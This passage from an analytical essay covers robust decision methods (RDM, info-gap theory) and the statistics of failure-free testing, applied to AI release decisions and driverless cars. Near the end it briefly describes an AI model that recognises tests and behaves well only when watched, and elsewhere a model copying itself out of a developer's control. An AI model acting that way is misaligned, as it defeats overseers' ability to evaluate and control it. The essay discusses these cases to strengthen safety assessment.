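5. They revise the options to deal with the failures, add any futures they had overlooked, and run the analysis again.

In *exploratory modelling*, analysts use a computer model to work out what would follow from different sets of assumptions, without having to claim that the assumptions are true.

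Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application from 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. The researchers simulated a varied population of energy users under a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They had far too many combinations of assumptions to test them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative ones. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and measured each policy's regret.

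The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people could learn about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy had these learning and scale effects. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. This is a two-dimensional version of the break-even analysis described earlier.

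Revising the options can matter as much as comparing them. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of London, which has to decide how high to build a wall along the Thames to last until 2100. Climate models don't give reliable local forecasts that far ahead. Analysts can test different heights against many possible changes in water level and urban development, and the results may suggest a kind of wall that nobody had proposed.

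### A release decision in eighteen futures

An invented example shows how the steps apply to an AI model. The developer is unsure about three things. The chance that the safeguards fail could be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. The loss from a failure after full release could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. A rival may or may not release a similar model soon. These possibilities combine into 18 futures.

Full release is worth 100 minus the expected loss. Limited release is worth 60 minus a tenth of that loss. Holding the model is worth 0 if the rival is slow and −20 if the rival is fast. The developer counts any result of zero or more as acceptable.

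| Option | Acceptable futures | Conditions in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 12 of 18 | Expected loss above 100 |
| Limited release | 14 of 18 | Expected loss (from full release) above 600 |
| Hold | 9 of 18 | The rival releases soon |

In this example, limited release is unacceptable only when the loss is 100,000 and the chance of failure is at least 1%, so the developer can design an option for those conditions. Suppose the developer restricts access further and adds a fast shutdown procedure. These changes lower the value of limited release from 60 to 45 but cut the expected loss to a hundredth of the expected loss from full release. The new option is acceptable in 16 of the 18 futures.

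In the two futures where the new option still fails, it scores −5, compared with −440 for the original limited release and −4,900 for full release. A count of acceptable futures doesn't show this difference, so the developer also needs to look at how badly each option fails. It then has to decide whether the extra protection is worth giving up about 15 points in the milder futures. RDM shows this trade-off, but Lempert and colleagues don't claim that it determines the best strategy.

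### Do counts of futures contain hidden probabilities?

RDM researchers do often recommend a rule for the final choice, *robust satisficing*. To *satisfice* is to settle for an option that meets a standard instead of seeking the best one. Robust satisficing means picking the option that meets the standard in the widest range of futures:

$$\max_{a}\ \mu\big(\{s\in S : u(a,s)\ge t\}\big)$$

*S* is the set of futures, *t* is the lowest acceptable payoff, and μ measures how much of the set meets that standard. In the example above, μ counts futures, and the rule picks the new version of limited release. Another form of the rule takes a set of probability assignments and counts those under which an option's expected utility is acceptable.

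Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether μ is really a probability. Counting every future equally ranks the options the same way as giving each future the same probability, scoring acceptable results 1 and all others 0, and averaging the scores. The operations researchers who proposed an early robustness measure in 1972 acknowledged this.

The number of futures in which an option is acceptable depends on how finely the analyst divides them, and so does the result of the equal-probability rule. Suppose the analyst replaces "the rival is slow" with four cases, in which the rival takes one year, two years, three years or longer. Holding is now acceptable in 36 of 45 futures and the original limited release in 35, so holding moves ahead even though nobody has learned anything about the rival.

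Counting probability assignments instead of futures has a similar problem. The method is appealing because a policy that looks best under one guess about the probabilities may be disastrous under most of the others that the evidence allows, but determining what counts as "most" again requires weights. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that weights on probabilities reduce to a single probability. A developer that gives equal weight to a 1% and a 5% chance of failure is in effect using a 3% chance, and could have used ordinary expected utility from the start.

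Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one could reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one item on the list is true. Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, the right response is a whole set of probability assignments, none of which is correct on its own. The weights would then measure how much of the set supports an option. However, RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct assignment exists. The reply also doesn't work when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

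The objection affects the count more than the rest of the method. However the analyst divides up the rival's timing, limited release fails only when the expected loss from full release is above 600. A board can discuss whether such a loss is plausible without asking how many simulated futures contain it. The board still has to judge likelihood, but only for that condition rather than for the whole future.

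### Why settle for "acceptable"?

Robustness doesn't require satisficing. In 1966 the management scientist Martin Starr proposed the *domain criterion*, which picks the option that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should instead prefer an option that is merely acceptable under most of those assignments.

They answer this using voting theory, treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Plurality voting can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of the probability assignments favour limited release and 40% favour holding. If staff propose two slightly different versions of limited release, each might get 30%,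 and holding would win. Under approval voting, most assignments that support one version would also support the other, so neither version would hurt the other's chances. This matters for release decisions because staff can divide almost any option into as many variants as they like.

The advantage depends on a fixed standard of acceptability. RDM researchers usually define an acceptable result as one with small regret, but give no general rule for how small. Adding an option can then make another one unacceptable, the same weakness that minimax regret has. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote-splitting is the more serious concern. They add that an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if every other policy would have led to the same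 result.

A fixed standard suits a release decision well when the main concern is to avoid mass deaths. But the developer has to choose the standard, and that choice can decide the result. If the developer raises the lowest acceptable payoff from 0 to 80, full release meets the standard in 6 of the 18 futures, and no other option meets it in any. Full release would then be the rule's choice, although it does terribly in several of the other 12 futures. If no option meets the standard in any future, the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

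Mogensen and Thorstad are cautious about their own defence of robust satisficing. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but a voting method that needs no standard of acceptability might be better still. Nobody knows yet whether robust satisficing leads to better long-run results, because its tools are recent and the policies they are meant for play out over decades.

### Info-gap theory and the size of the error

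Info-gap theory measures robustness by how wrong an estimate can be before a decision stops being acceptable. Yakov Ben-Haim developed it from work on the reliability of mechanical systems. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes its central question as how much the data and models can err while an action still gives an adequate result. The *robustness* of a decision *d* is

$$\hat{\alpha}(d)=\max\Big\{\alpha\ge 0 :\ \min_{u\in U(\alpha,\tilde{u})} r(d,u)\ \ge\ r_c\Big\}$$

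Here *ũ* is the best estimate of an uncertain quantity, *U(α, ũ)* contains every value within *α* of that estimate, *r(d, u)* is the result of decision *d* if the true value is *u*, and *r<sub>c</sub>* is the lowest acceptable result. The analyst widens the range around the estimate until it includes a value that makes the result unacceptable.

In the first release table, full release had an expected utility of 10 − 1,000*p* and limited release had 4 − 100*p*, where *p* was the chance of serious harm. Suppose the developer estimates *p* at 0.2% and needs an expected utility of at least 1. Full release meets this requirement until *p* reaches 0.9%, so its robustness, or how far *p* can rise above the estimate, is 0.7 percentage points. Limited release meets it until *p* reaches 3%, so its robustness is 2.8 points. If the developer needs at least 5, the robustness of full release falls to 0.3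 points, and limited release can't meet the requirement at all. If the developer needs 8, which is the expected utility of full release at the estimate, there is no room for error. A higher requirement always leaves less room for error, and it can also change which option is most robust.

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, argues that info-gap theory is unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it searches only around the estimate and stops at the first failure, whatever lies beyond. Under deep uncertainty, the estimate may be little more than a guess, with no reason to think the truth is nearby. Engineers have long used info-gap's robustness measure, under the name *radius of stability*, to study small disturbances. Sniedovich also shows that the measure is a form of maximin applied to the area around the estimate.

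Suppose a developer estimates that a rival will release a similar model in 12 months, though anything from 0 to 60 months is possible. Plan A works if the rival takes between 4 and 20 months and fails otherwise. Plan B works unless the rival takes between 17 and 19 months. Plan A tolerates an error of 8 months and Plan B an error of 5, so Plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory. Yet Plan A works for only 16 months of the 60-month range, while Plan B works for 58. The calculation with *p* avoids this problem because both options get steadily worse as *p* rises, so the option that tolerates the larger error also works over the wider range.

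Ben-Haim disputes that info-gap theory is a worst-case method. Unlike info-gap analysis, applying maximin to the whole range requires a known worst case. If there is no limit to how wrong the estimate could be, there may be no worst case. Ben-Haim also accepts that the size of an error is unrelated to its likelihood. In a 1994 passage reproduced in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Ben-Haim wrote that the information needed to judge the likelihood of failure is missing, and that pretending otherwise could be dangerous.

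This answer supports using the robustness figure as information. If a board learns that release remains acceptable until the true risk is 4.5 times the estimate, it can consider whether the estimate could be that wrong. The answer defends ranking options by robustness less convincingly, because preferring the option that remains acceptable under a larger error makes sense only if large errors are less plausible than small ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a filter whose failure rate the developer measures every month, but for the chance of losing control of an AI system, it is hard to say which estimate to search around.

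### Driverless cars in 500 futures

The real application closest to an AI release concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares a policy that allows the public to use these cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The comparison uses a model of road deaths over several decades. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list its main inputs:

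- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change
- when the new cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and how much they change the demand for travel
- how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether owners can upgrade the ones already on the road

The model predicts none of these. The user supplies assumptions, and the model calculates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

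Kalra and Groves examined 500 futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

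Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the cars faster when the release is later. In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the stricter policy allows any on the road.

In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting under nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any conditions, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The totals could be comparable if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible.

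Much of the result follows from how the policies work. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver prevents deaths from its first day on the road, unless it also leads people to drive much more. If people drove 15% further in such cars, deaths would rise by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). Without such an increase in driving, waiting can save more lives only if it somehow produces much safer cars sooner, but in the study, experience on the road is a major source of improvement. An earlier RAND article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), goes further, arguing that even cars slightly worse than human drivers could save more lives overall if early use made them improve fast enough.

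Kalra and Groves concluded that a "middle ground" between the policies may save the most lives (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, 2017). They didn't recommend allowing the cars at the first sign of an advantage. People may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people, and Kalra warned that one bad crash could halt the industry, possibly leading to the greatest loss of life of all. This is also a robustness argument, because an early policy that does best in every simulated future could do badly in a future the simulation left out.

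The engineer Philip Koopman raises a broader objection in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where he argues that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for deciding whether the cars are safe enough. A policy can save lives in total while causing the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived, and a count of deaths can't show whether that is fair to them. RAND also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because Kalra's spouse ran a robotics company that was developing driverless vehicles. RAND states that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

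### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The study's conclusion depends on three assumptions that may not hold for a general-purpose model: each failure does limited harm, use makes the product safer, and there is a known baseline to compare the product with.

A car crash usually kills only a few people, so the harm from early mistakes stays small compared with decades of benefits. Many AI failures, such as bad advice and faulty code, are similar. But an AI model that helps someone start a pandemic could cause more deaths in one incident than its everyday use ever prevents. Suppose early release saves an extra 520,000 lives, as in the RAND comparison, but also creates a chance of an incident that kills 100 million people, and waiting would avoid that risk. Waiting then saves more lives on average if the chance is above 0.52%. None of RAND's 500 futures could reveal this if the simulation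 leaves out such incidents. Even with cars, the harm might not stay small, since a cyberattack or a faulty update could affect a whole fleet at once.

Driverless cars improve through use because each mile can expose them to new roads, weather and situations. AI developers also learn from use, especially about frequent problems such as wrong answers and common ways around a filter. They learn much less about rare catastrophes, because the first may occur only when it is too late to benefit from the lesson. Attackers learn from use too and adapt to a model's weaknesses, whereas weather doesn't adapt to a car's. Developers also can't update other people's copies of published weights. Improvement through use is therefore a good reason to release a model whose likely failures are frequent, visible and repairable, but a poor one when the main concern is a single disaster.

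The baseline for self-driving cars is the number of people who die in crashes with human drivers, which was more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016. "10% safer" therefore has a clear meaning, although Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to show a car is that safe before it is in wide use. Test driving alone would take decades to prove it. Some uses of AI have comparable baselines, such as doctors' error rates or the record of cybercrime before AI could assist with it. Loss of control has no such baseline because people don't face that risk without advanced AI. The alternative to releasing an AI system also changes every few months as rivals release new models, whereas the death rate from human driving changes slowly.

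All three assumptions are most plausible for a narrow use of a model, such as reading medical scans in a hospital that already records its doctors' mistakes. For a general release, an analyst could keep the method but would have to add futures with very large losses, attackers who adapt and rivals who respond. Those additions could easily overturn the conclusion that waiting never saves lives.

### Proposals to use these methods for AI

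No published study applies the full RDM method to the release of a frontier model, but there are proposals to use it in AI policy. For example, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum encourages AI governance researchers to use simulations of social and technical systems to search for robust policies. Thorstad's account implies that RDM works only when people understand a problem well enough to model it. The cybercrime models from Murray and colleagues might meet this condition. An analyst could add release options to them and look for the conditions in which each option fails. Loss of control would be much harder to model, since researchers disagree about which steps would lead to it.

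*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses the ideas behind RDM to criticise developers' safety policies. These policies concentrate on preventing harm through tests before release and limits on use. They contain much less about how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would coordinate if prevention failed. Most of their triggers also concern one type of hazard inside one company. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is.

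Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and exercises and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

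Part of the argument comes from experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, their contributions to preventing the catastrophe collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha thinks players' doubts about what others would do caused much of the collapse, and that sharing plans would help remove those doubts. Sharing plans could also help with a release decision. In the example with 18 futures, holding fails only when a rival releases soon, so a developer that knew its rivals' plans could better judge whether holding was worthwhile.

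The registry would test responses against scenarios, but Mengesha doesn't simulate how well the registry would work. Mengesha acknowledges that the scenarios might be too narrow, that companies might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that filed plans might create false confidence. A simple version would need only scenarios, regular exercises, willing participants and a body to review the plans, so a government could try it without waiting for an international agreement.

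### Resilience

The registry is one form of *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover when prevention fails. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject policies based on the probability of AI catastrophe, also favour resilience because it is useful under very different views of how AI will develop. For example, repairing software flaws faster reduces the damage from AI-assisted attacks whether they are common or rare and whichever company's model the attackers use, whereas holding back one developer's model doesn't protect against attacks that use another's.

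In the earlier example, suppose better backups and faster repairs cost 5 points and halve the loss when safeguards fail. The original limited release would then be acceptable in 16 of the 18 futures instead of 14, without further restricting who can use the model. But a developer can't create most of this protection alone. Mengesha points out that the benefits are spread across society while the organisations that provide it bear the costs, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

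Resilience also takes time to build, and a release decision has to reflect the defences that exist at the time. A developer that justifies a release by citing repairs that hospitals could make, but haven't, is relying on repairs that may never be made. Resilience offers little against harms so large that nobody could recover from them. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for existential risks, and argues only that some additional effort would now do more good if it went into preparing for failure.

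## What failure-free testing can establish

Preventing harm requires a system that rarely fails, and the most direct evidence of that reliability is a long run of trials without a failure. Such a run proves less than people often expect, especially when the failures they worry about are rare.

### The 3/*p* rule

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, whatever happened on earlier trials. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs a run so long that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

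$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below one in a million.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so less than 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries.

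Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. About 96 people would die over that distance. Measuring a lower rate equally precisely would take even longer.

"95% confidence" means that a car with a death rate of *p* would have had a 95% chance of failing the test. It doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose only one design in 100 is safe, and the other 99 have a death rate of *p*. Nearly every safe design would pass the 275-million-mile test, but so would 5% of the others. Only about 17% of the designs that passed would be safe. How much a tester can conclude from a clean record therefore depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand.

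### Very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't show that software is reliable enough for the most critical uses. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. They show that someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, that person would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

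In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar result for a program allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers usually fix the faults they find, but extrapolating from the improvement is of limited help, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and each later repair achieves less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model to six programs and found that, to reach the aircraft standard, just finding the last fault that mattered would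 take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one.

A good record with earlier products isn't enough to show very high reliability either. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They conclude that anyone claiming very high reliability needs strong beliefs before testing begins, and a scientific basis for those beliefs.

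Strigini still holds this view. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where the driving record is the only evidence of safety, and added that their calculation assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier evidence. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Most people cannot justify a complete prior, so they often pick a mathematically convenient one. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

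*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use it as follows:

1. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
2. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with this statement.
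3. Among these, the assessor finds the prior that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is below *p*, where *p* is higher than ε.
4. The assessor updates that prior with the test results and reports the confidence that remains.

With no failures, the least favourable prior has just two possible failure rates. The probability θ has to go somewhere between zero and ε. Putting it all at ε does the claim the least good, because that is where a clean record is least likely. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, does the most damage just above *p*. The claim is false there, but only barely, so an unsafe system has the best possible chance of producing a clean record. After *n* clean trials, the confidence *c* that the rate is below *p* is

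$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For small rates, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>, and the same goes for *p*. Dividing the probability that the claim is true by the probability that it is false gives

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

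In the driverless car example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and ε is a goal a hundred times stricter, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met (θ) | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
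| 95% | none |

The method can require fewer miles than the 3/*p* rule, even though it assumes the worst wherever the assessor has no evidence. But the last two rows show that the required distance depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who needs 69 million miles is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, so the driving only has to raise confidence to 95% in the much weaker claim that they are as safe. If a critic persuades the assessor to start from 80% instead, the required distance doubles.

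Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible source for such a belief. Many driverless cars have a backup system that does something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. If it doesn't use machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. An assessor could then ask how many similar backup systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable source for θ if good records exist, but by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, ten successes and no failures would only just justify 90%.

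### Claims that testing cannot reach

No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε. The assessor has stated only the probability, θ, that the rate is at or below ε, so all of that probability could lie exactly at ε. Supporting a stricter claim requires evidence for a stricter starting belief. Claims slightly weaker than ε can be supported, but they take many more miles than the 3/*p* rule suggests. With θ at 90%, showing that the rate is below 1.1 times ε takes about 69 billion fatality-free miles, compared with 25 billion under that rule.

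A prior that is pessimistic about one question can be optimistic about another. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that reusing a "worst-case" prior for a new question will lead people to overestimate safety. Suppose θ is 90% and the cars have driven 300 million miles without a death. The worst prior for the claim "as safe as human drivers" places the remaining 10% of probability at the human death rate. The clean record has almost ruled that rate out, so the expected death rate is about 1.6 per 10 billion miles. If the prior had placed the 10% at about a third of the human rate, the record would have reduced that probability less, and the expected rate would be about 2.4 per 10 billion miles.

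The second prior is therefore worse for an expected-utility calculation, which uses the average rate. But it would make the first claim certain, because both of its possible rates are below the human rate. A developer that has to answer both questions needs a separate worst-case prior for each.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

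The city totals that Waymo publishes add up to 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million in the classical calculation. If nobody had died in a crash over those miles, the record would give 94.8% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the 2013 average. Under the conservative method, an assessor would reach 95% only if they started with slightly more than 50% confidence in the stricter goal. But Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show that the miles were fatality-free.

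The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. With a count of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 86% below the human one, assuming that the human benchmark is exact and that the cars' crash rate stayed constant. Waymo's cars have also reached the distance that human drivers cover per death without taking centuries, because the company tested them by putting them into service.

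Other evidence suggests caution about applying the average elsewhere. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Quartz (2026) adds that the record comes from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. The national death rate covers every kind of road, so matching it in five cities doesn't show that the cars would match it on country roads.

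### After a failure or an update

A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. For a claimed limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% starting confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the total rises to 3.9 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior gives a car that meets its goal a death rate of one in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the tested car is unsafe. The assessor can reduce the required mileage only with evidence that cars that meet the goal also have occasional fatal crashes.

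An update weakens the evidence from past testing, because that testing was done on the old version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues find that the new version needs another 19 million fatality-free miles before the assessor can claim 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million, because the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, only a belief that it is probably no worse than an old version that might meet it.

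At 80% confidence, once the old version has driven far enough without a failure, each further clean mile increases the number of clean miles that the new version needs. This is because a very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and therefore more likely that the new one is worse.

A steady trend towards fewer failures doesn't solve this. Testers often count *disengagements*, the moments when a human driver takes over from the car, because they are much more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on them. The latest update may have broken the trend, and testers won't see this in the data until the car fails again. As the cars improve, drivers may also trust them more and become less likely to step in when they should.

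### Later extensions

Recent work shows that an assessor can easily be less cautious than intended. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how many clean trials it takes to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests without failing. With a *uniform prior*, a common choice that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the answer is 4,602 trials.

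Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches these probabilities, an assessor needs 46,861 trials. An assessor who used the uniform prior but could not defend its exact shape would have run only about a tenth of the trials needed.

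Missing detail in the records can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes these two kinds of failure makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it matters a lot after one. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures may calculate that a certain number of failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence in the monitor, while one who knows which kind occurred may need a thousand times as many, or may find that no number is enough.

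This is because the second assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor never makes that kind of mistake. If so, seeing the mistake once is decisive evidence that the monitor isn't good. Evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake keeps a single mistake from being decisive.

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but failures often come in clusters. A car may make several mistakes in the same storm and then none for months. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who doubts independence and starts with too little confidence can become less confident after a long series of tests without a failure.

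A simplified example shows how this can happen. An assessor is 99% sure that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each trial, independently of the others. The assessor gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the system always fails under 2% of conditions and never under the rest, and that conditions stay the same throughout the test. In that case, the system has a 98% chance of passing, however long the test is. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the assessor is still 97% confident in the first possibility. After 100,000, that confidence is below 1%, because a system that fails once in 10,000 trials would almost certainly have failed by then.

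Part of this result comes from assuming that the good system's failure rate is exactly one in 10,000. A sensible assessor would come to suspect that the rate was lower. But the example correctly shows that repeating a test under the same conditions does not reduce doubts about other conditions.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

These methods work well for frequent, minor failures and require little testing. Suppose a company uses a model to sort invoices and wants to show that the model missorts fewer than one in 1,000. Under the 3/*p* rule, it needs about 3,000 correct results. If the company is already 90% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 830 under the conservative method. Software is also easier to test than cars, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once and test millions of prompts.

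Failure-free observation is an impractical way to show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the limit is a one in ten million chance per year, and supporting it by observation alone would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Starting with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal a hundred times stricter would reduce this to about 7.5 million years. Their safety case relies on capability tests instead, but these produce useful evidence only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same, and someone notices the failures.

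A general-purpose model could break the first condition by recognising a test and behaving differently during it, like the system in Tokson's example that learned to appear inactive. A language model takes in the whole text of a test, including anything that makes the test look artificial.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it is unsafe in ways that testing would reveal, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but behaves well whenever it is being tested. Perfect results on an unlimited number of tests would eliminate only the second possibility, raising the assessor's confidence that the model is safe to 80/90, or 89%. To reach 95%, the assessor would need some other reason to put the third possibility below about 4%. Making the tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use could help.

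Tests can also miss abilities because the testers didn't know how to bring them out. If testers try 300 times to get a dangerous result and never succeed, they can claim that their own methods work less than 1% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to someone with a better prompt or better tools. The oversights in Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview are a reminder that even a developer with full access can underestimate its own model.

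Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Attackers choose the environment in which the safeguards do worst. Even an attacker who uses the same methods as the testers can keep trying. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* under the 3/*p* rule. At that rate, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

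One remedy is to count whole attack campaigns instead of single prompts. In each trial, a skilled team with a fixed budget would try everything it could think of. This resembles real misuse more closely, but evaluators would need 59 failed campaigns in a row to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 such teams would succeed. The claim would also cover only teams with similar skills and budgets, and would no longer hold once someone published a new technique.

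The second condition, a stable system, rarely holds for long. Salako and Muhammad restrict their 2026 results to periods between significant updates or changes in operating conditions. An AI system can change when its developer retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new tool. In the driving example, the new version needed little extra testing only because the assessor was 99% sure that it was no worse. That belief is reasonable for a small correction to a filter, but much harder to defend for a new model with greater abilities, because those abilities may make it more dangerous.

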